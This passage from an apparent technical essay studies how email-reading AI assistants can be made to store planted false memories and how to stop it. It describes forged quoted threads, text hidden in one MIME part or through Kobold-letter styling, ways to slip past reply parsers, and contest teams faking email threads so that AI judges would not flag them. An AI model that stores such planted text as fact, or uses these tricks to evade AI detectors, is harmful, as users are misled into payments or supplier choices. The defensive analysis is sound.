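Telling the model not to save anything from outside material is easier than asking the user to confirm each memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. A plain warning in the system prompt did little for GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and personal details. Putting markers around the outside text, with a strict reminder not to form memories from it, cut GPT-5.5's rate to 4.6% but left DeepSeek V4-Pro's at 78.8%. An automatically optimised warning worked best on most models, but when the attackers adapted to it, Kimi K2.6's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

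These results suggest that a warning can help a great deal with a particular model, but that a developer who changes models may lose the benefit without noticing. A check in the software behaves the same way with any model. In the same study, the models still saved what users directly asked them to save under both the plain and the optimised warning, so an assistant can follow the strict rule against learning from documents and still have a working memory.

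OpenClaw's developers told The Hacker News that operators should send untrusted email to a separate reader agent that has no memory, file or shell tools and passes only a summary to the main assistant. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. It would stop the reader agent from writing to memory, but an accurate summary of the invoice could include the supplier preference, and the main assistant could then store it, so the software would have to treat the summary as email text too.

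OpenClaw also said that it was considering source labels, audit logs and confirmation prompts for memory writes based on outside content.

### Three objections

One objection to this rule is that users approve requests by habit. If an assistant reads sixty emails a day and proposes a note for one in six, the user gets about 300 requests a month, nearly all of them harmless. After a few weeks, many people would press "accept" without reading. The rule might then do harm, because the assistant would have more reason to trust a planted note that the user had approved.

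This is the most serious objection, and none of the three studies measured how people respond to such requests. A developer can reduce the number of requests by collecting them into one weekly list and proposing only facts that will matter for months. The developer can also let unanswered proposals lapse, so that a user who ignores the list stores nothing. These measures help, but they don't protect a user who accepts everything.

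Another objection is that nobody is there to ask during a background run. Zhang and colleagues had their highest success rates on both assistants in background runs, so exempting them would remove the check where it is most needed. Instead, a run at six in the morning can add a proposal to the list for the user to answer at lunchtime. In the meantime, the assistant keeps whatever it needs for the current task in its short-term memory. Some memory systems already save their notes after the conversation has ended, so a delay would fit how they work.

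The third objection is that a ban loses useful facts, such as an airline's confirmation of a return flight on 14 October. Often the assistant doesn't need to store such a fact, because the email is still in the mailbox. When the user asks about the flight, the assistant can find the email and answer from it, naming the airline as the source. If the user has deleted the email, the assistant loses the fact too, which is the right result if the fact was planted.

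That works only when the assistant has a reason to search. If the user asks for a meeting on the afternoon of 14 October, an assistant with no note about the trip may book it without looking for flights. Over a year, small failures like this could make the assistant noticeably less useful, so users might switch the check off.

### Rules between a ban and free storage

The assistant stores the fact with the same source details as in the comparison procedure, and the software shows them to the model as a source label whenever it retrieves the note. Users can also use the label to delete everything that came from one message.

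The scoring by Zhang and colleagues gives some indirect support for this. Their judge counted a falsehood as stored only if the assistant adopted it as its own knowledge, not if it appeared only as a quotation or a throwaway note. They evidently considered a note that reads as somebody else's statement a weaker result for the attacker. But they assumed this, and didn't test whether labels change later behaviour. Markers around outside text have had mixed results, so a model may ignore a label on a stored note too.

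The software has to add the label itself, because a model that has read the planted text might leave it out. Any later note based on a labelled one must also carry the label, or copies like those Yang and colleagues observed would lose it.

Stored facts could have expiry dates. A note about a flight on 14 October can expire on the 15th, and a fact without a natural end date could expire after thirty days unless the user confirms it. This protects against planted notes that sit unused until a relevant question comes up, but not against one that the assistant uses the next morning. Copies have to keep the original expiry date, or each rewrite would keep the false note in memory for longer.

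Asking for confirmation only for notes about payments, contacts and security settings, where a false note can do the most damage, would sharply reduce the number of requests but could miss harmful notes. Travel dates would be stored without a request, but so might the invoice's thirty words, which contain no account number, address or password. A filter that sorts notes by subject could file them under general preferences, even though they may later affect where the user's money goes. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation (false memories that promote one product or disparage another) was among the easiest kinds to plant.

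The list therefore needs a fourth subject, anything presented as the user's own preference or standing wish. Senders rarely need to tell a user what that user prefers, so this should add few confirmation requests.

The three rules work better together:

| Possible note from an email | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Return flight on 14 October | Stores it with its source and deletes it on 15 October |
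| New bank details for the supplier | Asks the user |
| New phone number for a colleague | Asks the user |
| The user prefers this supplier | Asks the user |
| The museum closes on Mondays | Stores it with its source for thirty days |

The software can also ask again when the assistant is about to act. If the assistant is placing an order because of a labelled note, the user can see the note and its source before paying. People are probably more careful at that point than when reviewing a list of proposed notes, because they are being asked about something they want done. The second check would also catch a note that the software had sorted under the wrong subject.

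### What choosing the right part still adds

Requiring the user's confirmation protects the assistant's memory, but hidden text can still harm a user who acts on a false summary, like those in the Forcepoint experiment, even if the assistant stores nothing.

The user also needs to be able to check a proposed note against the email. If the note comes from a plain-text part that their mail program doesn't display, they won't find the information in the version they see. They may decline the note, or they may accept it because they assume the assistant learned it somewhere else.

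If the pipeline reads only the displayed text, the software can require every proposal to quote a sentence from that text exactly and to open the email at that sentence. The software should copy the quotation directly from the message, because a model that has read planted text might word the request misleadingly. If the sentence isn't in the displayed text, the software drops the proposal without asking the user, which also means fewer requests.

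If the thirty words are in the invoice's footer, the user sees the supplier's sentence and address, and a question about their own preference that they can answer without investigating.

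## Quoted threads: text that may not come from the person it names

A user can judge a supplier's claim about the user's preferences more easily when it appears under the supplier's name than when the email seems to show the user making it. Most replies include a copy of the earlier messages. The sender's mail program makes that copy, the sender can edit it, and no program checks it against the original.

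### How replies carry earlier messages

In plain text, a mail program usually introduces the older message with an attribution line, such as "On 3 September, Priya wrote:", and starts each quoted line with ">". Some programs instead insert a divider reading "Original Message" or a block of From, Sent, To and Subject lines. *How Gmail collapses quoted text* (Warden, 2008) lists these variants.

In HTML, the quotation usually sits inside a blockquote element or a container with the mail program's own markup. *Reply & Attachment Extraction*, documentation from AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for AI agents, covers the markup of Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail, and attribution lines in English and at least ten other languages. The description of *talon*, Mailgun's library for separating replies from quotations, notes the "absence of any formatting standards in this area".

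All of these formats only affect how the quotation looks. The sender supplies the words. Nylas, which sells an interface for sending mail from other software, tells developers in *Microsoft don't include the body of previous messages in a Thread* to put the earlier message into the body themselves if they want recipients to see the whole conversation. Developers could put in any other text the same way, and a valid DKIM signature doesn't show that the quotation is genuine.

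### What a sender can do with a quotation

Suppose the supplier adds a quoted email below the invoice, dated three weeks earlier, in which the recipient seems to say that this supplier is their first choice. The recipient never wrote it, but the model reads a first-person statement under its user's name. If a developer has the assistant ask for confirmation before storing notes, except for what the user typed, that exception has to cover only words typed to the assistant. Otherwise the assistant could store the forged statement without asking.

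Even an accurately quoted message can mislead an assistant. AgentMail warns that an agent can mistake an old quoted request for a new one, so an assistant might act on an instruction that the user has since withdrawn.

A sender can also alter a quotation in only one version. Suppose the recipient ordered 40 boxes, and the supplier's reply quotes the order with 40 in the HTML part and 400 in the plain-text part. The recipient reads the HTML and sees the correct number, but an assistant that reads the plain text sees an order for 400 boxes attributed to its user. The comparison procedure would catch this because it requires numbers to match. It has to remove the ">" marks first, or it will treat ">Please" and "Please" as different words.

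The sender may not need two versions to hide text, because mail programs hide quoted text themselves. Allegheny College tells its staff and students that Gmail hides text they have already seen in the same conversation behind three dots. Kahn (2008), asking the GNOME desktop project to copy the feature, wrote that Gmail instead went by position, hiding anything quoted after the end of the sender's own text. If the reply was written above the quotation, Gmail would therefore hide the whole quotation.

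The two descriptions predict different results for a forged quotation. If Gmail folds only text it has shown before, the forgery stays visible because no earlier message contains it. If Gmail folds by position, the forgery is hidden behind the dots. Other reports suggest that neither rule is reliable. In *New simplified email threading quotes dont work as expected*, Jordan12 complained that Gmail and Outlook on the web did not collapse the quoted section of customer-service emails from Zendesk. A Zendesk employee replied in October 2023 that mail programs' folding is sometimes unpredictable. In *If starting with a quote, email begins with ellipses*, a user of the forum software Discourse reported the opposite problem, in which an email that opened with a quotation had its new text hidden too.

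Folded text counts as displayed text because the recipient can open it, but probably few people click the three dots under an invoice. The mail program does the folding, and the email's HTML contains no sign of it. A pipeline that applies visibility rules, or screenshots the message in an ordinary browser engine, will therefore treat the quotation like any other paragraph. The pipeline should keep quotations separate from the new text and not assume that the user has read them.

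### A hijacked thread in a phishing email

Attackers already add conversations to emails to influence software. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that Sublime Security found among users of Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. The published sample opens with a fake notice about a shared document and a button that leads to a password-stealing page. Dozens of empty elements then push the rest of the message far down the screen. The message continues with a block of text meant to confuse AI security scanners, followed by a hijacked email thread that began as a Zendesk support ticket and had nothing to do with the recipient.

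Scholten and Filar say attackers commonly use fake and hijacked threads to make a scanner mistake an email for legitimate business mail. Sublime's detection engine used the unrelated thread as one of its warning signs and flagged the emails as malicious. Scholten and Filar don't report whether the thread fooled other scanners, and the campaign did not target assistant memory. But an assistant that read the whole message would have found strangers' correspondence in its user's inbox and might have saved facts from it.

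Sublime describes the text aimed at scanners as hidden, but the code sets it in dark grey at ten pixels. On a white background, both Rspamd's colour test and SpamAssassin's size test would count it as visible. The attacker relied on placing the text far down the page, and neither test measures position.

### Invented correspondence in the LLMail-Inject challenge

A public contest run by Microsoft and others provides more evidence that attackers find threads useful. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on 839 participants who tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't requested. Each entry had a subject and a body, so there was no second version to disagree with the first. The participants made 461,640 attempts against two smaller models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, protected by various defences. In the main phase, fewer than 1% of the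 attempts got past every obstacle.

Some of the most successful teams made up email exchanges. One joined several email dialogues written by a language model and reported that the thread's length and coherence made another model, acting as judge, less likely to flag the email. Another said its most effective method was embedding two emails in one. Some published entries contain a pasted block of From and Sent lines naming a made-up colleague or department. The teams described their own methods and didn't run controlled comparisons of these tricks.

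The challenge's closest evidence on quoted blocks is a prompt for writing new attacks, which Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 distil from successful attacks in the second phase. The prompt lists a quoted block among thirteen places to put an instruction. The researchers give no success rate for any of these places, so the challenge can't show whether an instruction works better in a quotation than in a footer. It also measured whether emails were sent, not whether false memories were stored.

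Tests by Abdelnabi and colleagues show how hard it is for a detector to work on real threads. They ran their detectors on 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain inline replies and quoted text. The detector that looked only at the text flagged none of them, but versions of it had caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks that triggered the assistant's sending tool in the main phase. The model used as a judge caught 99.4% of those attacks and flagged 5% of the Enron emails. Together, the detectors flagged 10%, which would mean six false alarms a day for someone who receives sixty emails.

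### Cutting the quotation out

A reply parser looks for the usual signs of a quotation and removes what follows. AgentMail runs one on every message it stores and provides the result alongside the full body. In its example, a colleague asks to move a demo to Thursday, and the extracted reply is "Thursday at 2pm works. I'll send an invite." An assistant that reads only the extract can't tell what is happening on Thursday. AgentMail's solution is to fetch the whole thread and list each message's new text under its sender.

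The parser doesn't use the original message, so it works the same way when that message is missing. In that case, the assistant loses the context, but it also avoids false quotations in any format the parser recognises.

A sender who knows the format rules has several ways round them:

- **An unfamiliar introduction.** The supplier can write "in your email of 3 September you told us" and leave out the usual marks. The parser keeps the sentence as new text.
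- **A false marker.** An attribution line above the genuine invoice can make the parser cut the amount due, so the assistant's summary omits something the recipient can see.
- **A reply between quoted lines.** AgentMail keeps the whole message in its plain-text extract when the sender answers inside the quotation, because cutting would lose the answers. A sentence added below a forged quotation might trigger this exception. The HTML extract still cuts at the first quotation.
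- **An empty result.** AgentMail's sample code uses the full body when there is no extract. A message made up entirely of quotation could come through whole if the parser left nothing.

### Asking the mailbox provider for the new text

The provider has the rest of the conversation, so it should be able to identify new text better than a parser can. For Outlook mail, Microsoft offers a property called uniqueBody, which it defines as the part of the body that is unique to the current message. A program has to request it by name. The Gmail fields described earlier include no equivalent.

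Which text counts as "unique" depends on the mailbox. In *uniquebody is not very unique*, Detilium asked why the same property in an older Exchange interface returned the whole thread. Another developer, Nicolas R, answered with a test. He sent an Exchange mailbox a message from an outside account that already contained an older message, and the property returned both. After a reply from the mailbox and another message from the outside account, the property returned only the newest sentence. He explained that the property returns everything for the first message in a conversation.

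When the original is missing, the quotation therefore reappears as if it were new text. This can happen to honest replies too. Aameer (2026), in *Microsoft Graph Webhook*, found that Exchange put replies from outside senders into new conversations, although their headers pointed to the right earlier messages. A Microsoft forum moderator replied that Exchange relies mainly on its own header, which outside systems may not preserve. However, Microsoft's *Work with conversations by using EWS in Exchange* describes conversations in terms of the standard identifiers. In Nicolas R's test, the outside reply did join the conversation, so the behaviour may depend on the sender's software.

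Microsoft's description of uniqueBody doesn't explain how Outlook separates new text from old. If Outlook compares the words, a forged quotation should come back as new text, which is accurate because the sender wrote it. If Outlook relies on markers, it may drop the forgery, along with genuine text under a false marker. A developer can send test messages to find out which method it uses. A request for uniqueBody can also fail, as sriram s (2024) found by requesting properties one at a time (*Graph Request on email messages fails with "ErrorItemPropertyRequestedFailed"*). The pipeline shouldn't give the model the full body when this happens.

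### Looking up the original

Every email has a message identifier, which the sending system assigns. A reply normally lists the identifiers of earlier messages in two headers, In-Reply-To and References. Aameer's software already matched these headers against stored identifiers to group emails into cases, and the moderator said this agreed with the recommended approach. A pipeline can use the same match to check quotations:

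1. Read the identifiers in the reply's two headers.
2. Find the messages with those identifiers in the mailbox, including sent mail.
3. Extract the displayed text of each message, leaving out anything it quotes in turn.
4. Look there for each quoted sentence, with the matching rules used to compare the two versions of an email.
5. If the sentences match, drop the quotation and give the model the stored message under its real sender. If they don't, treat the quotation as the words of whoever sent the reply.

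Giving the model the stored message also deals with selective quotation. The recipient may have written that they would like to make the supplier their first choice, then that they couldn't decide before January. A reply that quotes only the first sentence matches the stored text but misrepresents the email.

When the original of a quoted message is missing, the software can't tell whether the quote is forged or the user deleted the original. It also can't check messages sent before the user joined the thread, and joining late is common and innocent. The assistant may need those messages to answer a question about what the others decided. The software can let the model read them, marked as text that the sender attributes to someone else, and keep them out of memory.

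Forged quotation markers achieve little here. The software correctly treats a quotation in an unfamiliar format as the sender's own words. If the sender gives the identifier of a genuine email, the software looks up that email and uses its actual text. However, an attacker could first send a message under the user's address, with an identifier the attacker chose, and quote it later. The software should therefore accept only sent mail as evidence of what the user wrote.

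Sent mail can also contain text the user didn't write. When the user answers the supplier's invoice with "Thanks, will pay Friday", their mail program copies the invoice below the reply, perhaps with the false preference in it. The third step therefore leaves out anything the stored message quotes, so that the pipeline doesn't attribute the supplier's claim to the user.

### A false quotation in two matching versions

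Suppose the invoice arrives as a reply to the order that the recipient sent on 3 September. The order asked for 40 boxes and gave a delivery address. The supplier's reply contains the usual 100 distinct words and a false quotation, which adds 30 more including its attribution line:

```
--inner
Content-Type: text/plain; charset=utf-8

... the letter: 100 distinct words ...

On 3 September 2026, the recipient wrote:
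> ... a preference for this supplier, which
> the recipient never expressed ...

--inner
Content-Type: text/html; charset=utf-8

<p> ... the same letter ... </p>
<p> On 3 September 2026, the recipient wrote: </p>
<blockquote> ... the same false preference ... </blockquote>
```

Both versions have the same 130 words in the same order, no styling hides any of them, and the DKIM check passes.

| View | What the model reads | What happens to the false preference |
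|---|---|---|
| Read the plain-text part | 130 words, with ">" before each quoted line | The assistant may store it as the user's own statement |
| Read the HTML part as displayed | 130 words, possibly with no sign of where the quotation ends | The same |
| Compare the versions | 130 words, all of them shared | The software allows it into memory as the supplier's claim |
| Store nothing without confirmation | 130 words | The software asks the user |

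The plain-text part has a small advantage because the ">" marks show which lines belong to the quotation. A pipeline that strips the HTML tags removes the blockquote tags too, leaving only the attribution line to mark the quotation, so anything the supplier writes below the quotation may also look like the user's words. The pipeline can avoid this by marking the start and end of each quotation itself.

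The comparison labels the sentence correctly, since the supplier did send it. A developer could make the label wrong by trying to be more precise and recording each quoted sentence under the name in its attribution line.

Confirmation is the only one of the four that asks the person who would know, but the user may get it wrong. The sentence appears under their name with a plausible date, and few people remember exactly what they wrote in an order three weeks ago. If the software has looked up the original, it can show the real order beside the proposed note. The user can then see that the order lists 40 boxes and the delivery address but doesn't mention a preferred supplier.

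## Forwarded emails and attached messages

The supplier's thirty words can also reach the recipient through someone the recipient trusts. Suppose the supplier sends the invoice to the recipient's colleague in purchasing, who forwards it, so it arrives under the colleague's name. The software can't look up the original as it would for a quoted reply, because the recipient's mailbox never held it.

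### Two ways to forward

When a mail program forwards a message inline, it copies the old message into the body of the new one, much as it does when quoting in a reply. The resulting email has one plain-text part and one HTML part. When the program forwards a message as an attachment, it encloses the whole old email as an attached message (message/rfc822).

The choice affects what happens to the thirty words. If the colleague's program builds an inline forward from the displayed HTML and converts that into new plain text, it drops the supplier's plain-text part and the words planted there. But if the supplier hid the words in the HTML, the program may copy them with the markup, and a crude converter may then write them into the new plain-text part as ordinary text, making the two versions agree.

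An attached message keeps the supplier's email as it was, including any mismatch and the supplier's DKIM signature, which the recipient's software can often still verify. An inline copy has no such signature, because the colleague's server signs whatever the new body contains.

Attaching a message also multiplies the choices a pipeline has to make, because each message has its own plain-text part, HTML part, sender, date and attachments, and perhaps its own quoted thread. If one message contains a second that contains a third, software that picks either the plain-text or the HTML version of each can end up with any of eight combinations.

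### A stranger's words in a colleague's email

Here the colleague forwards the supplier's original invoice as an attachment, with a covering note of 20 words:

```
multipart/mixed                       <- the colleague's email
    multipart/alternative
        text/plain                    <- the covering note, 20 words
        text/html                     <- the same 20 words
    message/rfc822                    <- the supplier's email, complete
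        multipart/mixed
            multipart/alternative
                text/plain            <- the invoice, 100 words + 30 planted
                text/html             <- the invoice, 100 words
            application/pdf           <- the invoice as a file
```

A common way to get the text of an email in Python, a programming language much used for this work, is to visit every part and join the plain text:

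```
for part in msg.walk():
    if part.get_content_type() == "text/plain" and not part.is_attachment():
        text += part.get_content()
```

For the colleague's email, this code produces 150 words under the colleague's name, although the supplier wrote the last 130 and 30 of those never appeared on anyone's screen. A remark about a preferred supplier looks like the supplier's boast when it is in an invoice, but it looks like a company decision when it is in an email from purchasing.

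The second condition in the code doesn't exclude the text of an attached message, even when the message is marked as an attachment. According to the documentation of Python's email library, `walk()` goes into attached messages, even though their type isn't "multipart". The attachment mark, if there is one, is on the message/rfc822 part. The code skips that part and then visits the plain text inside it, which has no mark of its own. The documentation's example is a bounce, the notice a mail server sends when it can't deliver something. `walk()` finds four plain-text parts in it, the last of which belongs to the returned message. This behaviour has confused people trying to document it. In *is_multipart and walk should document their treatment of 'message' parts*, Murray (2014) told a contributor that the library did the opposite of what their draft said.

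The same library has a safer function, `get_body()`, which returns the single part that is the best candidate for the body and by default prefers HTML to plain text. For the colleague's email, it returns the covering note. Another function, `iter_attachments()`, lists the remaining parts, including the supplier's message, but it looks only one level down. If a mailing list has wrapped the email in another container to add a footer, the function returns a container instead of the supplier's message inside it. The developer therefore has to open containers and stop at each attached message.

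JMAP, a standard interface for reading a mailbox from a program, stops at attached messages by default. *JMAP Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019) defines the body structure as the full tree of parts "without recursing into" attached messages, and the option to fetch all text values stays within that tree. An attached message appears in the list of attachments, but a program must make a separate request, Email/parse, to read its contents. A developer who forgets about attached messages loses the supplier's text under JMAP, while the Python loop attributes it to the colleague. Losing the text is the better mistake because the assistant can still report an attachment it hasn't read.

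JMAP's search is less strict, since Jenkins and Newman let a server match words inside attached messages when a program searches body text. An assistant searching for its user's preferred supplier could find the colleague's email because of words in the attached message that the colleague didn't write.

Connectors that keep the first plain-text part they find can do worse than the loop. Suppose the colleague's program wrote the covering note only in HTML. If the connector receives a tree that includes the attached message's parts, the first plain-text part is the supplier's, so the connector returns the supplier's text as the body and discards the colleague's note.

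### SpamAssassin bug 3069

In 2004, SpamAssassin developers argued about whether an attached message is part of the body. A user had noticed that when somebody forwarded an email as an attachment, the filter treated the attached headers and an encoded Word document as body text, which triggered rules by mistake (report 3069 in the project's tracker, *non-text part inside of forwarded message included in "body"*).

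One developer wanted to leave attached messages out because, as far as the team could tell, only Apple Mail displayed them inline with the outer message. Another participant replied that Thunderbird and Mozilla's mail program had an option to do the same, which he always kept on. An Apple Mail user said it showed the outer message, then the attached message's sender, date, recipient and subject, followed by its full text. According to SpamAssassin's *need safer way to render attachments for broken clients* (2003), the filter had begun delivering suspected spam as an attachment beneath a report, but Apple's program displayed the spam anyway. An AI assistant that reads every part of an email would also read the attached spam.

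Supporters of scanning said that spammers would otherwise put their advertisement in an attached message and call it a forward. Opponents said that spammers could equally use a password-protected ZIP file. Supporters replied that a forwarded message looks far more innocent and is easier to open.

The best argument against scanning attached messages was that it could mistrain a spam filter. The administrator of a mailing list receives legitimate notices with spam attached, and may train the filter to accept them. The filter would then learn the spam's words as signs of legitimate mail. An AI assistant makes much the same error when a colleague forwards a stranger's claim and the assistant stores it as the colleague's own.

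By late April, two developers opposed parsing attached messages and one supported it, and they moved the argument to another report. They had trouble agreeing because the filter gives each email one score, so the attached text either counts towards the outer email or doesn't. An assistant can read both messages and keep them separate. Whether the recipient has seen the attached message still depends on the mail program, so the assistant should treat it like a folded quotation.

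The spam filter's behaviour also changed over the years. Martinec's *body and rawbody rules ignoring attached header in a bounce?* (2008) describes a rule that failed to find words in a message attached to a bounce. Another developer replied that he thought such rules ignored attached messages by design. An assistant's developer shouldn't assume that a spam filter has checked an attached message.

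### Kobold letters

Inline forwarding has a different problem, because it can change the text that people see. Lutra Security's *Kobold letters* (2024) describes emails that show one text to the first recipient and another to the person who receives the forwarded copy.

A sender can hide a paragraph that appears only after the email is forwarded. A CSS rule can target elements at a specific position in the HTML tree. When Thunderbird forwards an email, it encloses the old message in one more element, which moves everything in the message one level down. The sender hides the paragraph with one rule and adds a second rule that displays it at the new depth. The forwarder sees nothing unusual, but the next recipient sees the extra paragraph under the forwarder's name. If the recipient phones to check, the forwarder will confirm having sent the email.

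Lutra Security demonstrated this in three mail programs and reported it to their makers on 5 March 2024:

| Mail program | Effect of forwarding | Response in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | Text can appear or vanish | Mozilla discussed mitigations but left them for later |
| Outlook on the web | The same, although Outlook rewrites the email's style rules | Microsoft closed the report on 26 March without immediate action |
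| Gmail | Hidden text can appear, but visible text can't vanish | Google said on 9 April that it was working on a fix |

Gmail removes an email's styling when it forwards the message, so a sender only has to hide text in an email and wait for someone to forward it. This happens after the forwarder presses send, so the hidden words don't appear while the forwarder is writing a comment. Lutra Security suggested removing the styling earlier, in the editor, where the forwarder could notice the text. The article doesn't mention a finished fix for any of the three programs, and says that nearly every program that displays HTML mail probably had the weakness in some form. A developer can check the current versions by forwarding a test email that contains a hidden sentence.

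Thunderbird already had a partial defence. *Product decision regarding HTML/CSS email and digital signatures* (Engert, 2020) describes an attack, reported by researchers in 2019, in which someone who replies to a prepared email digitally signs text they can't see. The attack used conditional rules, which show different content on different screens, and Thunderbird 78 removed those rules by default. Users complained about broken layouts, and the developers debated whether to turn the protection off. Kobold letters work without conditional rules, so the defence didn't stop them.

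Suppose the supplier hides the thirty words this way and the colleague forwards the invoice inline. The colleague saw 100 words, but the recipient sees 130, and a pipeline that correctly extracts the displayed text will extract all 130. The assistant has then correctly read what its user can see, but it would be wrong to conclude that the colleague saw the thirty words, let alone agreed with them.

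Lutra Security notes that the sender can also use hidden text, styled as an overlay, to cover the comments a colleague adds above the forwarded message. A pipeline that tests each element's size and colour would give the model both the comments and the overlay, while one that reads an image of the email would give it only the overlay.

### Handling a message inside a message

The pipeline should split an email at every attached message and process each message as if it had arrived alone, extracting the displayed text, comparing the versions and recording what it withheld. If it pooled the parts, it would compare the colleague's HTML with the supplier's plain text and find meaningless differences. In the 2004 discussion, a developer suspected that SpamAssassin's rule for comparing alternative parts was misfiring on attached messages.

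Processing each message separately also keeps one message's styles from affecting another's text. During the Thunderbird debate, Dirk Steinmetz attached a test email to show how styles leak into replies. In programs that displayed attachments inline, the styles also leaked into his own message and made it unreadably black. A pipeline that let styles leak this way would lose the outer message's text.

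The software should label each piece of text with the author of the message that directly contains it, and with whoever forwarded it. The covering note is then labeled as the colleague's, and the invoice as the supplier's, forwarded by the colleague. For an inline forward, the software takes the author from the sender line above the copied text, and anyone in the chain can edit that line.

That label may be wrong, because whoever builds an attached message can put any name in its From line. For example, a spammer can send an email to a dead address with the user's address as the sender, and the receiving server will bounce it to the user with the spam attached. Under the labelling rule, the assistant would label the user as the spam's author, so the sent-mail test for quotations has to apply here too.

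Forwarding an email should not make its text more trusted. The software can treat each piece of text as only as trustworthy as the least trusted person in its forwarding chain, since anyone in the chain could have written or altered it. An email therefore counts as a stranger's if a stranger wrote it and a manager forwarded it, or if a stranger forwarded what appears to be a manager's email. If an attached message has a valid DKIM signature from its author's domain, the software can ignore the forwarder when deciding how much to trust the message.

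The colleague may endorse the invoice in the covering note. "Let's use them for paper from now on" is the colleague's own statement, and the assistant can record it as such. "I agree with the below" is harder to record, because the colleague agreed with whatever was on their screen. Steinmetz noted that attackers could exploit vague replies such as "I approve this" in the same way. The assistant's note should say that the colleague approved an email from the supplier, without copying the supplier's sentences into the approval.

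The pipeline should extract the displayed text again after each forwarding instead of reusing an earlier result. If the assistant serves a whole company and can access both mailboxes, it can also compare the colleague's copy with the recipient's. It should warn about any sentence that appears only in the recipient's copy and that the colleague didn't type. Layout differences don't need a warning, because mail programs routinely rewrite an email's markup when they forward it, as Mapp's *why forwarding html emails can break formatting* explains to marketers. Forwarding can also reveal harmless text, such as a preheader line that the newsletter's own style rules had hidden.

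A program that reads attached messages needs a limit on how many levels it follows, and SpamAssassin's developers learned that how it treats anything past the limit matters as much as the number. The filter first followed attached messages all the way down, until certain emails crashed it. The developers then limited it to one level and had it treat anything deeper as text. In SpamAssassin's *Misparsing of message causes binary attachment to be treated as text* (2005), an administrator complained that forwards of forwards were causing hundreds of false alarms a day because the filter was reading encoded files as words. The developers eventually agreed to treat the deeper levels as hidden, like other attachments. One participant thought the limit should be at least five levels.

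According to its source code, SpamAssassin 4.0.2 parses up to twenty levels deep by default and stops after 1,000 parts in any one container, recording that it did so. An assistant needs far fewer levels, since each one gives the model more text to read. Five would probably cover most legitimate chains. Beyond that depth, the pipeline should give the model nothing and tell the user that the email contains further messages the assistant hasn't read.

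Under these rules, the model reads 120 words of the colleague's email with the invoice attached, 20 labeled with the colleague's name and 100 with the supplier's. The 30 planted words stay in the record of withheld text.

### When the user forwards an email to the assistant

Some assistants have their own email address, and users forward messages to it. A user who forwards a hotel booking presumably wants the assistant to do something with it, and quite possibly to remember it. Treating the booking as a stranger's unconfirmed claim and asking about every detail would irritate the user.

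This objection is right about the user's intention. People forward emails deliberately, and they forward far fewer than they receive, so a few questions about forwarded emails are less likely to wear the user out than questions about the whole inbox. If the user writes "remember the dates" in the covering note, the software can store the dates without asking, with the hotel as their source.

Kobold letters are most harmful when a user forwards one and asks the assistant to remember it, because the user has approved only the text they saw. The user might read a 100-word invoice, but the assistant receives 130 words when the user forwards it. If the assistant treats "remember this" as covering the whole message, it stores thirty words the user never read. If it can read the user's mailbox, it should take the text from the original there. If it can't, it should reply with the exact sentences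 it proposes to store, so the user can spot any they didn't see, such as one about a preferred supplier.

The software must also confirm that the user forwarded the email. Anyone who learns the assistant's address can write to it under the user's name, so the software should accept instructions in a covering note only if the email passes the sender checks for the user's domain. If an automatic rule forwards every message from certain addresses, those messages pass the checks too, because the user's own account sends them. The user didn't choose them individually, so the assistant should treat them like any other incoming email.

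## How often honest emails disagree, and how far planting depends on hiding

Comparing the two versions of an email is useful only if honest emails don't fail the comparison too often and a good share of planted text is hidden from the recipient. A developer who relies on the user's confirmation instead assumes that attackers won't need to hide their text. Researchers have measured very little about how often honest emails fail the comparison, and most of the evidence on how much planted text is hidden is indirect.

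### Looking for a rate of honest divergence

Nobody appears to have published the share of honest emails whose versions differ, though SpamAssassin's developers could already measure it. SpamAssassin's *Hit Frequencies* describes a script of the same name that reads the logs from a run over sorted mail and reports how often each rule fires on spam and on legitimate messages. For MPART_ALT_DIFF, the rule that compares the two versions, it would report the share of honest emails in which more than 99% of the HTML's words lack a match in the plain text.

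Published totals for the whole filter are little help in estimating how often a single rule fires on honest emails. In one test that Apache, the foundation behind SpamAssassin, posted with the source code, the filter wrongly marked 3,622 of 614,639 legitimate messages as spam, or 0.589%. A single rule can fire on a larger share of honest emails than that, because a rule worth two points doesn't by itself push an email to the five-point threshold.

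SpamAssassin's scores for MPART_ALT_DIFF give only a weak hint about how often honest emails disagree. One of its lists of tests gives the rule 0.790 points when every kind of test is on. In the list for another version, the figure is zero, which switches the rule off. A low score suggests that the rule does little to separate spam from honest mail, perhaps because it fires on too many honest emails or repeats what stronger rules already catch.

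The clearest sign of trouble is SpamAssassin's exemption for meeting requests from Microsoft Exchange, which contain an HTML part and a calendar file but no plain text. Its developers say in a comment that they want to ignore these "because of the high FP rate" (false positives). A calendar file records the time and place in labelled fields for software, while the HTML is written for a person, so the two can describe the same meeting in mostly different words.

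The exemption covers only emails with that structure. If an invitation also has a plain-text part, the code compares the plain-text and HTML versions and adds the calendar file's words to the plain-text list. Suppose the HTML and the plain text contain the same 30 distinct words, and the calendar file adds 70 more. The companion rule MPART_ALT_DIFF_COUNT fires when the ratio is above 3, and here it is 100 to 30, or 3.3. An assistant's pipeline would make the same mistake unless it kept calendar files out of the comparison.

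Interactive AMP versions cause similar trouble. In *AMP content causes MPART_ALT_DIFF_COUNT SPAM warning*, a user of Adobe's community forum wrote that filters flagged a marketing email heavily, and that the warning disappeared when the user removed the AMP version. SpamAssassin 4.0.2 counts AMP as HTML, which would lower the ratio, so the filter was probably an older version that counted the AMP markup as plain text.

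The threshold may be as high as 99% because honest emails often differ in part and a lower one would have flagged too many of them, or because the spam of the time contained filler so unrelated that a lower one would have caught little more. Buttondown's remark that blank parts are an "extremely common" cause also leaves open how often honest emails disagree, because it concerns only emails that have already set off the rule. Blank parts could explain most of those even if the rule fired on only one honest email in a thousand.

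The rate also depends on what counts as a divergence. Near-total mismatch may be rare. But if one sentence that appears only in the unseen version is enough, the rate could be very high, since a plain-text part may reword the footer or add a line about viewing the message in a browser.

### Why most alarms would be false

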